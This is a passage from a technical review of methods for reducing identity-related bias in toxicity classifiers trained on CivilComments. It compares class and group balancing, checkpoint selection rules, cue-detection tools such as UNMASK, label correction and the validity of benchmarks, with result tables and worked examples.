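| JTT | No | 67.8% ± 1.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% ± 1.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 71.8% ± 1.4 |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 72.0% ± 1.9 |

Class-balanced sampling does as well as JTT and takes about half as long per pass through the data. The similar performance is unsurprising on CivilComments, where JTT's error set contains nearly all the toxic comments. Group DRO, which adjusts the group weights during training, does no better here than sampling the groups equally, but on MultiNLI it beat the next best method by more than eight points.

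These results support only part of the sceptics' claim. Class-balanced sampling gains 6.2 points over standard training, 58% of the 10.7 points that group-balanced sampling gains. Koh and colleagues found a share of 94%. The 4.5-point difference between class-balanced and group-balanced sampling is about five times its standard error, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

### Choosing the checkpoint

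All the methods in the table used group labels in validation, even those that did without them in training. When Idrissi and colleagues instead selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell sharply. These are means over four datasets, two of text and two of images:

| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
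| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |

Standard training with a group-labelled validation set scores eight points higher than group DRO without one. JTT goes from slightly ahead of standard training to behind it. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it.

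Yang and colleagues avoided most of this loss without group labels by selecting models by worst-class accuracy, which on CivilComments is the lower of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments. To test selection rules, they recorded validation scores throughout training and used each rule to choose a stopping point. They compared each choice with an oracle, the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell below the oracle's by an average of 3.2 points with selection by worst-class accuracy, 8.2 points with selection by overall AUC, and 13.7 points with selection by average accuracy. Worst-class accuracy was the best rule on 10 of the 12 datasets.

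Selecting checkpoints by worst-class accuracy works on CivilComments for the same reason that class balancing does. Checkpoints that lean towards "non-toxic" can score well on average accuracy, but they score poorly on worst-class accuracy because they miss toxic comments. The rule is safer for some models than for others, since its shortfall on CivilComments had a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

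### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds.

They also sorted the datasets by what makes some groups difficult. A *spurious correlation* links an attribute to a label in training but not in testing. *Attribute imbalance* means that some attributes are much rarer than others, and *class imbalance* means the same for labels. *Attribute generalisation* requires a model to handle attributes absent from training. They list CivilComments under attribute imbalance and class imbalance, but not under spurious correlations.

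They measure the link between attribute and label with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.02 for CivilComments. The CivilComments figure compares the eight identities with one another. Using the four-group counts instead, which compare comments with and without any identity mention, also gives about 0.02. The classification is therefore reasonable, although a weak average link can still matter for identities that appear in abuse especially often.

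The benefit of rebalancing the last layer also depended on the main difficulty in the dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 12 points on datasets dominated by class imbalance and 8 on those dominated by spurious correlations, but did not improve on those dominated by attribute imbalance.

The individual results on CivilComments are less kind to class balancing than the sceptics might hope. In the setting without any group labels, in training or validation, Yang and colleagues obtained these worst-group accuracies:

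| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.2% |
| Class reweighting | 59.3% |
| Class resampling | 61.0% |
| Group DRO, with classes as groups | 61.5% |
| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 67.8% |
| Square-root class reweighting | 68.6% |
| JTT | 51.0% |

Full class reweighting did worse than standard training, but a milder version came first. About 17.5% of the training entries in this version of the dataset are toxic, so full reweighting makes each toxic comment count about 4.7 times as much as a harmless one. The milder version uses the square root of that ratio, about 2.2. Full reweighting may overcorrect, because once a classifier catches more abuse, harmless comments about frequently attacked groups can become the worst group. CRT, which keeps the features from standard training and refits the last layer with balanced classes, also did well.

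JTT's 51.0% alone is too little evidence to judge the method. In a separate experiment on model types, Yang and colleagues again trained BERT with JTT and selected by worst-class accuracy, and it reached 69.6%. The difference of almost 19 points is larger than most of the gains that debiasing papers report.

### Three ways to balance the classes

"Class balancing" covers several procedures, and they can behave very differently. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three:

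- *Subsetting* is class subsampling: it removes harmless comments until both classes have 30,515 training comments.
- *Upsampling* keeps everything but draws each batch equally from the two classes.
- *Upweighting* keeps the original sampling but multiplies the loss on each toxic comment by the ratio of harmless to toxic comments.

Upsampling and upweighting have the same effect on average. When LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments for 20 passes through the data without stopping early, worst-group accuracy under both methods collapsed and ended up no better than without any balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smaller toxic group, which consists of toxic comments without an identity mention. Over 20 passes with upsampling, a model would see each toxic comment roughly 88 times and each harmless one about 11 times, enough repetition for BERT to memorise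 the toxic comments.

Idrissi and colleagues avoided the problem by stopping class-balanced sampling after about four passes, using group-labelled validation data to decide when to stop. Class-balanced sampling, the sceptics' baseline, is simple to implement, but even with those labels it was not easy to tune. Its five best settings gave worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3% on CivilComments, while the range with group-balanced sampling was only 71.4% to 72.0%.

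Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsetting, partly because its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 51.2%, and suggest that it may discard most of an already small group. But LaBonte and colleagues found that subsetting can work well unless the larger class contains a small minority group, as in Waterbirds. The larger class in CivilComments has no such group when the data is divided into four coarse groups. Subsetting keeps every toxic comment and would still leave about 11,600 harmless comments that mention an identity. The smaller training set cannot explain the low score either, because group subsampling discards even more data and reached 71.8%.

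LaBonte and colleagues also propose combining subsetting with upsampling. On CivilComments, this worked best when they removed harmless comments until there were three for every toxic one, then sampled the two classes equally from the remaining 122,000 comments. Each toxic comment then appears three times as often as each harmless one, instead of almost eight times as often with upsampling alone. Worst-group accuracy on the four-group version was 77.6%, higher than with any of the three procedures alone. They would have chosen the same 3:1 ratio using either worst-class or worst-group accuracy on validation data, so finding it required no group labels.

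Earlier work by LaBonte and others on the same four groups reported worst-group accuracy of 63.8% for standard training and 81.8% for DFR with group labels. Against those figures, the mixture achieves about three quarters of DFR's gain, although the training setups differ.

Balancing also determines whether a larger model helps. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 million to 109 million parameters. Worst-group accuracy generally rose with size when the balancing method was suitable, but it stayed flat or fell when the classes were imbalanced or the method was unsuitable. The worst declines were on CivilComments. A developer who switches to a larger model and checks only average accuracy could miss such a decline.

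### What class balancing leaves in place

The main reply to the sceptics, which follows from Yang and colleagues' three factors, is that class balancing changes how common each label is but not the factor for the cue. A classifier that used only the cue would label every comment non-toxic if trained on the original data. After class balancing, 61% of comments with a mention are toxic, compared with 40% of the rest, so the same classifier would label every comment with a mention toxic.

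Equal class weights also leave the differences between identities in place. Based on the test counts, they would raise the toxic share to 78% for comments that mention Black people, 70% for those that mention Muslims, and 45% for those that mention Christians. A classifier that relies on these shares will flag harmless comments about Black people most often.

The results of *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a study of how errors differ between subgroups, fit this prediction. Its class-balanced logistic regression on single words and word pairs had its lowest group accuracy on CivilComments for harmless comments that mention Black people. That accuracy was 44.0%, so the model wrongly flagged more than half of these comments, compared with 60.1% accuracy for harmless comments that mention Muslims. A word-count model has little access to context, so the problem should be milder in BERT. But even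 the DistilBERT model that Koh and colleagues trained with group DRO on labels alone was 20 points less accurate on harmless comments that mention Black people than on those that mention Christians.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) gives better evidence that group balance matters in its own right. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues kept the classes equal and varied only the size of the minority groups, from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups. Both full training and last-layer retraining had higher worst-group accuracy when the groups were better balanced. On CivilComments, the correlation between the two was above 0.99. Since the classes were equal, class balance can't explain the improvement. In a direct comparison, group-balanced DFR also consistently beat class-balanced standard training.

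It is less clear how much this matters for the unaltered dataset. In CivilComments, the minority group is 61% as large as the majority group among harmless comments and 72% as large among toxic ones. These ratios are close to the balanced end of the range Hill and colleagues tested, so group balancing has less imbalance to correct than in their most skewed settings.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

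Debiasing methods need to be compared on the same test groups, but published descriptions of those groups can be ambiguous. Idrissi and colleagues mention using the four coarse groups to train group DRO, which suggests that they tested on the 16. However, LaBonte and colleagues list the same study among those that use the four-group version. Without knowing which groups each test used, we can't tell whether the ten-point difference between the mixture's 77.6% and class-balanced sampling's 67.5% is real.

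A fair comparison also requires the same information for selecting each model. In their setting with group labels in both training and validation data, Yang and colleagues report results selected on the test set, to show the best performance each method can reach. These figures are useful as upper limits, but they are not a fair standard for a method selected on validation data.

Equal tuning is just as important. Koh and colleagues generally tuned settings for standard training and reused them for other methods, and they left group DRO's step size at its default. This may have lowered group DRO's accuracy and so exaggerated the share of the gain that class balancing achieves. A weak starting model can also make a method look better than it is. Hill and colleagues found that much of the reported gain from class-balanced last-layer retraining on CivilComments arose because upsampling had already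 damaged the starting model.

A larger search does not guarantee a better choice of model when the smallest validation group has very few examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an image dataset with two validation examples in a minority group, where an extensive search could select a model that gets both right by luck. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which tests algorithms for learning over many groups, found that tuning by worst-group loss worked well with 26,000 training examples per run. With 260, it sometimes produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning by overall loss. CivilComments has a milder version of this problem, with about 175 comments in its smallest validation group.

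Repeating the chosen settings with several seeds shows how much of a difference might be due to chance. The spread can depend on the model as well as the method. In Ravuru and Srivastava's CivilComments tests, DFR's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three seeds with BERT and 0.3 with RoBERTa. A half-point lead might therefore be meaningful with RoBERTa but not with BERT.

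Results tables should report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, because it can reveal additional errors or a difference in datasets. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists two methods with almost the same worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, Correct-n-Contrast at 68.9% and AFR at 68.7%. Their average accuracies are 81.7% and 89.8%. On the full WILDS test set, Correct-n-Contrast would make over 10,000 more errors than AFR. The gap could also mean that the two results come from different versions of the dataset.

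Moderators also care about precision, the share of a classifier's positive calls that are correct, and the two accuracies together can fail to show when it drops. Across their models, Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision. In an invented test set of 10,000 comments, 1,130 are toxic. A classifier that catches 60% of the toxic comments and flags 3% of the harmless ones has a precision of 72%. If class balancing raises these rates to 80% and 10%, the classifier catches 226 more toxic comments, but almost half of its flags are false alarms.

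## Whether a low group score shows reliance on the cue

A low group score can have causes other than reliance on the cue. Suppose a classifier gets only 60% of harmless comments that mention Black people right. It may be treating the mention as a sign of toxicity, but these comments may also be harder to judge, or crowd workers may have labelled some of them wrongly. Debiasing addresses only the first of these causes.

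### Harder comments can look like bias

Koh and colleagues caution that differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, for example if raters disagree more often about comments that mention a particular identity. One could check this by training a model only on comments that mention Black people and testing it on other such comments. Every training comment would contain the cue, so the model could not use it to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. If accuracy stayed low, the cause would have to be the comments or their labels.

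Koh and colleagues call this a test-to-test comparison. It is fair only if the special training set is as large as the ordinary one, which would require 269,038 comments about Black people. The training data contain fewer than 11,000 such comments, so they could not run the comparison.

An invented example shows how misleading the group scores can be without such a comparison. Suppose comments have either mild wording, which is toxic 5% of the time, or hostile wording, which is toxic 60% of the time. These rates are the same whichever identity a comment mentions. The best possible classifier ignores the identity and flags all hostile wording. Two identities differ only in how often the wording is hostile:

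| | Identity A | Identity B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with hostile wording | 20% | 50% |
| Toxic comments | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Accuracy on non-toxic comments | 90.5% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on toxic comments | 75.0% | 92.3% |

The classifier here ignores mentions of B, yet it has the low accuracy on harmless comments and high accuracy on toxic ones that one would expect if it treated those mentions as evidence of toxicity. The toxic shares are close to those of WILDS test comments that mention men (15.4%) and Black people (31.5%). The accuracies on harmless comments are also close to the 88.4% and 72.2% that Koh and colleagues measured for those two groups after balancing the losses on the two labels. The 16-point gap in their results is therefore compatible with a model that ignores identity.

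Equal scores are not conclusive either. Koh and colleagues point out that if some groups are noisier or harder than others, a classifier can have the same error rates for every identity and still treat them inequitably.

### Testing for the cue by editing it out

A more direct test is to change the cue in a text, keep the rest, and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to do this without a list of suspected cues. Language models carry out most of the work:

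1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a rule in the programming language Python, such as "the text contains 'superb', 'excellent' or 'wonderful'".
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. The program then removes near-duplicates.
3. Statistical tests select the rules that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
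4. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often when the pattern is present but the label is different.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the label the same, and the classifier scores both versions.

Because each cue is a program, running it on the whole dataset gives the same answer every time. On CivilComments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 rules from 5,000 comments, and 223 remained after the second step. The third step measures each link with an odds ratio, the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it. For any identity mention, the counts in the four-group version give

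$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{17{,}784/90{,}337}{12{,}731/148{,}186} \approx 2.3.$$

UNMASK requires a rule to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts of the data, and it corrects for testing many rules at once. It then ranks the remaining rules by odds ratio, how often they apply and how well they predict the label, and keeps the top ten.

The screening test is close to what a group score measures, since it looks for errors on texts where the cue points to the wrong label. Ravuru and Srivastava do not accept this as proof of reliance, because something else about those texts could cause the errors. That is why they add the fifth step. If $x_j$ is an original text, $x'_j$ its edited version and $y$ the label that goes with the cue, the effect over $n$ pairs is

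$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)\bigr).$$

They conclude that the classifier uses the cue if removing it lowers the predicted probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. An edit counts only if the rule no longer detects the pattern and Qwen3-32B gives the edited text its original label without being told what it was.

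### All ten cues on CivilComments

Both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten cues in each of three training runs. Six of the cues contain identity terms and together cover every WILDS identity except male and female. The other four are words about racism and sexism, insults, interjections, and frequent use of "you". Removing interjections had the smallest effect on BERT, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by 24 points. In a stricter test, GPT-4o removed one cue and left the others in place. Nine of the cues still had a significant effect on BERT, but interjections no longer did.

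Removing frequent uses of "you" lowered BERT's predictions by 40 points. No WILDS group covers that cue, so a classifier could rely on it heavily and still have high worst-group accuracy.

Comparing the two models also shows that group scores track reliance only loosely. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy under standard training was 3.3 points lower than BERT's. But for all six rules with identity terms, removing the pattern changed RoBERTa's predictions 0.3 to 1.8 points less than BERT's. These results don't support Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation that RoBERTa scored lower because it had absorbed more of the link between identity and toxicity. Something other than reliance on these words probably lowered its score.

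The rules can also replace human group labels. For each cue, Ravuru and Srivastava formed four groups from the cue's presence and the toxicity label, made them equal in size, and pooled the balanced groups across cues. They then refitted the last layer with DFR. With the nine cues that passed the stricter test, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. With all ten cues, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. Both worst-group results slightly exceed the 70.1% they cite for DFR with human group labels.

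To find out how much of BERT's gain came from the choice of cues, they repeated DFR with cues from simpler sources:

| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 92.6% |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% ± 6.9 | 90.4% |
| Language model proposals, untested | 65.1% ± 4.2 | 89.7% |
| Single words that pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% ± 0.9 | 90.5% |
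| UNMASK | 71.8% ± 1.9 | 91.0% |

The single words in the second row are all insults, not identity terms. Balancing the data on them still raised worst-group accuracy by almost 6 points on average, although the result varied widely between runs. Every row after the first also balances toxic and non-toxic comments, which is enough to explain a good part of the gain. The increase to 71.8% therefore doesn't show that BERT stopped using identity mentions.

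Ravuru and Srivastava also directly measured how much BERT relied on the cues after debiasing, though they don't specify the task. DFR reduced the average effect of removing the cues by 62%. If the same reduction applied to identity terms on CivilComments, where the original effects were 43 to 52 points, removing those terms would still lower the predicted probability of toxicity by 16 to 20 points.

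### What the edits can't isolate

An edit that removes a cue also changes other things, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, so the measured drop is the effect of the whole edit. For example, GPT-4o may make an angry comment more polite while removing the name of a group. The comment could still count as toxic and pass the label check, but a less confident prediction would be appropriate.

A human reviewer examined 50 of the accepted edits from CivilComments and agreed that 49 kept their label. This makes outright label changes an unlikely explanation for drops of 40 points or more, but it doesn't rule out a change of tone. A useful control would have GPT-4o rewrite the same comments just as heavily but keep the cue.

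UNMASK is also limited to cues that a short program can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and class imbalance among the things it misses. Missing class imbalance is a serious limitation on CivilComments, because the scarcity of toxic comments is a major reason for low scores on the toxic groups.

### No reliance found on IMDB

On IMDB, UNMASK again selected ten cues strongly associated with the labels (average odds ratio 5.1). Eight occurred in enough reviews to test, and BERT used none of them. Removing a cue changed the predicted probability by 0.7 points on average, and no change was statistically significant.

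All ten cues are ordinary sentiment words, so Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. When they used the eight cues for debiasing anyway, DFR left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1% for standard training. Seven of the eight methods they tried stayed within half a point of standard training. The exception, LEACE, erased much of the model's information about sentiment and lowered accuracy to 72.2%. On other datasets, DFR gained about one point on short film-review sentences and lost almost four on tweets.

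This is reassuring about the method, since a procedure that found reliance everywhere would be useless. It also suggests that rewriting alone doesn't change predictions much, although IMDB reviews are long enough that one edit leaves most of the evidence in place.

The test does not show that sentiment classifiers are free of spurious cues. UNMASK favours patterns that occur often, so the name of a single actor or director is unlikely to be among the top ten. GPT-2's heavy reliance on inserted actor names is therefore consistent with the result. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the sentiment test with only one model and one random seed.

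### Missed abuse or false alarms

Even when a classifier relies on identity mentions, worst-group accuracy may measure a different kind of error. With standard training, the lowest group accuracy tends to come from missed abuse. Koh and colleagues' model was weak on toxic comments about other religions, and Ravuru and Srivastava's was weakest on toxic comments about Christians. In the class-balanced model from *Fisher-Glass Learning*, the lowest accuracy comes from false alarms on harmless comments about Black people. Rebalancing the labels can therefore change which kind of error determines worst-group accuracy.

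A classifier can also be close to the point where a different group scores lowest. When Koh and colleagues balanced the losses on the two labels, accuracy was lowest on toxic comments that mention Christians, and only three points higher on harmless comments that mention Black people. Based on the test counts, the model missed about 390 of those toxic comments. It also wrongly flagged about 930 harmless comments that mention Black people and 1,520 that mention White people, but neither number affects worst-group accuracy.

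Ravuru and Srivastava found a case where worst-group accuracy ranks two classifiers in the opposite order from their false alarms. They used product of experts, in which a small model predicts the label from the cues alone. The main model is trained in combination with it, which reduces the benefit of learning the cues again. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's cues and 69.3% with the ten insult words.

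The version with UNMASK's cues was more accurate on harmless comments than the average for the three simpler cue sources. This held for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, with the largest gains for Black and LGBTQ mentions. It was less accurate on toxic comments for all eight, by up to 5.9 points, and it ranked lower because its weakest group was a toxic one. A website mainly concerned with wrongful flagging might reasonably prefer it.

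Average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.7% with standard training and 77.6% with product of experts and UNMASK's cues. Worst-group accuracy rose by seven points, but losses in some groups offset the gains in others. Standard training is weakest on toxic comments, so the losses were probably on harmless ones. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise while more harmless comments are wrongly flagged. Reporting the lowest accuracy among the toxic groups separately from the lowest among the harmless groups would show this with no extra work.

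### Raters who disagree

Both the group scores and the edits assume the toxicity labels are correct. CivilComments labels each comment by majority vote, so the label doesn't show how close the vote was. If 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a random panel of eleven would still have a 25% chance of a majority for "non-toxic". If 90% would call it toxic, that chance is well under 0.1%. A group with many disputed comments will therefore have noisy labels, and no classifier can predict the noise.

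Some disagreement is systematic. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed judgements by 16,221 people in the United States of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. On the same comments, women wanted removal in 33% of cases and men in 30%. Asian respondents had the highest rate of any racial group, at 39%, followed by Black respondents at 35%. Women and Asian respondents did not rate the comments as more toxic than others did, so part of the disagreement is about what a website should do with toxic comments.

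Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators in which one member's recorded judgement decides whether a comment stays. They measured how much of the toxicity each group perceives would be removed. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Teams that matched the US population also protected groups unequally. Across four realistic team compositions, including that one, the reduction for Black users never exceeded 13.5%, while for Hispanic users it reached 26.6%.

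The simulation uses no classifier and no CivilComments data, and a judgement about removal is not quite a toxicity label. But the same mechanism could affect any dataset that combines ratings by majority vote. If most raters overlook a kind of abuse that Black readers recognise, a classifier that also overlooks it will count as accurate.

### Training on biased labels

Biased labels also affect what classifiers learn. Bansal and Sharma suspected this when they estimated that the word "gay" raises the chance of a toxic label by 22 points. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, studied how to train a classifier when most labels are biased and only a few are better. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments from the original Civil Comments data and replaced those for another 878,620 with BERT models' predictions, which exaggerate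 the link between identity and toxicity.

Training on everything and then fine-tuning on the human labels gave the highest overall AUC, 94.9%, versus about 94.3% for training on the human labels alone. It also gave the highest subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC, averaged over 13 identities. But both measures rose and fell with overall AUC across the training strategies, so Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning had reduced bias or only produced a better classifier. Group accuracy has the same weakness, since a generally better model tends to improve on its worst group too.

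The negative average equality gap, which compares only the scores of harmless comments, does not reward general accuracy in this way. Training on the human labels alone did slightly better than the other strategies on this measure. Across the strategies, a harmless comment with an identity mention scored higher than one without it 67.7% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased classifier.

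Replacing most of the human labels with machine-made ones therefore hardly changed this bias. It must come mainly from something all the strategies share, such as the comments or the human labels, which Nanda and colleagues describe only as less biased. Their results were also sensitive to label quality. When the accuracy of the machine-made labels rose from 95% to 95.5%, the advantage of fine-tuning over treating both kinds of label alike shrank from 0.6 points of AUC to 0.1.

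### Correcting the labels

If the labels are part of the problem, changing them might help more than changing the training method. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on 86,000 tweets, with dialect as the cue. Raters, who saw only the text, often labeled harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, and classifiers learned to do the same.

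To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in this dialect that were labelled toxic into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets (12%). Three of the authors checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

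They compared a RoBERTa model trained on the corrected labels with several debiasing methods. Learned-Mixin is related to product of experts. AFLite discards training examples that are easy for simple classifiers, and DataMaps-Hard keeps only the third of the data that is hardest for a model. F1 combines precision with the share of toxic tweets found.

| Method | F1 | Harmless African American English tweets flagged | Extra flagging of Black authors |
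|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.3 | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Learned-Mixin | 92.3 | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| DataMaps-Hard | 92.6 | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Correcting the labels reduced false alarms the most. It also did best in the last column, which compares how often each model flags tweets by Black and white authors who reported their own race. This comparison uses no toxicity labels, so biased test labels cannot distort it, but it is a fair measure of bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often. Of the debiasing methods, DataMaps-Hard did best on harmless tweets in the dialect, but it barely reduced the gap between Black and white authors.

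The corrected labels lowered F1 by 0.7 points. Zhou and colleagues caution that F1 is not fully reliable here, because the test set still has the original labels and a model can score well by repeating the biases in those labels. In one example, a tweet in which someone writes that they "even piss myself off" has the test label "toxic", probably because of the one rude word. DataMaps-Hard classified the tweet as harmless, which counted as an error.

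Zhou and colleagues present the procedure as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and can produce toxic text itself. They recommend hiring raters who speak the dialect. CivilComments does not score groups by dialect, so the experiment also can't show how much correction would help there.

### How a fairer model can score lower

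Worst-group accuracy can penalise a fairer model in the same way. Take the comments in one group that have a toxic label, and suppose that a share $b$ of them are really harmless. If the classifier flags a share $h$ of the truly toxic comments and a share $f$ of the mislabelled ones, its accuracy on the group is

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-b)\,h + b\,f.$$

When the classifier flags a harmless comment that was mislabelled as toxic, the error counts as correct. Suppose 20% of the comments labelled toxic are actually harmless. A classifier that has learned the raters' bias flags 75% of both the abusive and the harmless comments, so it scores 75%. A fairer classifier flags 80% of the abusive comments and only 20% of the harmless ones, which is better on both counts, but it scores 68%. If this is the worst group for both, the more biased classifier scores seven points higher on the benchmark.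 Even a perfect classifier would score only 80% on this group, so its worst-group accuracy could be no higher than that, however well it did on the other groups.

Wrong labels also harm training, especially with methods such as JTT, but more accurate scoring would only require relabelling the test comments in the weakest groups. Only 520 toxic test comments mention other religions, so ten new ratings for each would take 5,200 judgements. Chen and Lee's results suggest that the new labels would still depend on who the raters are.

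## Whether a ranking carries over to other data, cues and larger models

Developers usually need a classifier for their own website, where the comments, cues and model may all differ from those in the CivilComments tests. A ranking of debiasing methods helps them only if it also holds there. Rankings can change even within CivilComments. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, UNMASK's cues gave a higher worst-group accuracy than a list of single words when the debiasing method was DFR, but a lower one when it was product of experts.

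### Agreement between benchmarks

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, took the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for about 20 methods and calculated how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates. A correlation near 1 means that methods that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other. Near 0, the scores on one are no guide to the other. These are the correlations with CivilComments:

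| Benchmark | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or other hair, in photographs of faces | 0.72 |
| MetaShift | Cats or dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.45 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds or waterbirds | 0.45 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | 0.32 |
| ImageNetBG | Objects against varied backgrounds | 0.07 |
| NICO++ | Objects in settings such as grass or water | −0.04 |

The ranking of methods on CivilComments agrees best with the ranking on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and only weakly with the ranking on MultiNLI, the only other text dataset. This may be because toxicity and blond hair are both rare labels, so class balancing helps on both datasets, while MultiNLI's labels are about equally common. The correlations are rough estimates, since they are based on only 20 methods. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from about zero to 0.74, and only the correlation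 with CelebA is clearly above zero.

Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. Standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods must get different scores. And the benchmark must agree most with other benchmarks on which the spurious cue causes a similar amount of difficulty. They measure this difficulty by training one model in the standard way and another with group reweighting, then comparing how well each predicts the labels $Y$ of the worst test group from its inputs $X$:

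$$K = \log\frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{standard model})}.$$

A high $K$ means reweighting helps the worst group a lot. CivilComments has a $K$ of 1.00, compared with 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI. CivilComments meets all three criteria, while MultiNLI fails the third and ImageNetBG fails all three.

Two problems weaken the verdict on CivilComments. Group reweighting also gives the two labels equal weight, and the worst group under standard training usually consists of toxic comments, so $K$ would be high even if the classifier ignored identity mentions. The third criterion is also hard to apply, because Bell and colleagues compare CivilComments almost entirely with benchmarks that contain images, though they note that a $K$ from BERT isn't comparable with one from an image model.

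Bell and colleagues recommend that developers with a new dataset calculate its $K$ and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. On five of eight test datasets, this choice did at least as well as the methods with the best average scores. But the gains were mostly below half a point, and on MetaShift the recommended method scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for simple resampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, resampling everywhere gives 72.3% and following the advice gives 71.8%. Bell and colleagues could not test the advice on CivilComments because they had no other valid text benchmark to compare it with. Resampling is a safe default there too, since it scored 72.50% and the best method, group DRO, scored 72.53%.

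### When the link between identity and toxicity reverses

Most benchmarks test a classifier on data in which the cue still works on average. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this is why standard training often wins on tests meant to penalize reliance on spurious cues. An early CivilComments study, *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020), avoided this problem by reversing the cue in the test set. In one training set, 80% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones mentioned a chosen identity. In the other, the figures were 90% and 10%, and in the test set they were 10% and 90%. Half of the comments in every set were toxic, so class imbalance was not a factor.

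They compared standard training with IRM, which penalises patterns that differ between the two training sets. For both methods, they trained a linear classifier on sentence vectors from a pretrained model.

| Identity | Standard, cue as in training | IRM, cue as in training | Standard, cue reversed | IRM, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
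| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

A program that used only the mention would score 85% before the reversal and 10% after it, so the classifier from standard training must have learned something besides the cue. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, the figures for Black mentions imply that this classifier got 93% of comments right when the mention pointed to the correct label and 43% when it pointed to the wrong one, compared with 85% and 55% for IRM. By this estimate, IRM reduced the gap from about 50 points to 30. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier that ignored the link between mention and label could reach about 80%.

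They also found that, instead of the mention, IRM relied partly on the length of the comment. Length predicted toxicity in a similar way in both training sets, so IRM treated it as a reliable cue, even though a moderator would be unlikely to accept it as a reason to hide a comment.

IRM gained up to ten points here, but Koh and colleagues found that it did no better than reweighting on the unaltered data. Either the strength of the cue or the choice of baseline could explain the difference, since Adragna and colleagues compared IRM only with standard training. Group balancing would have directly removed the link between mention and label, and might have done better than IRM on the reversed test.

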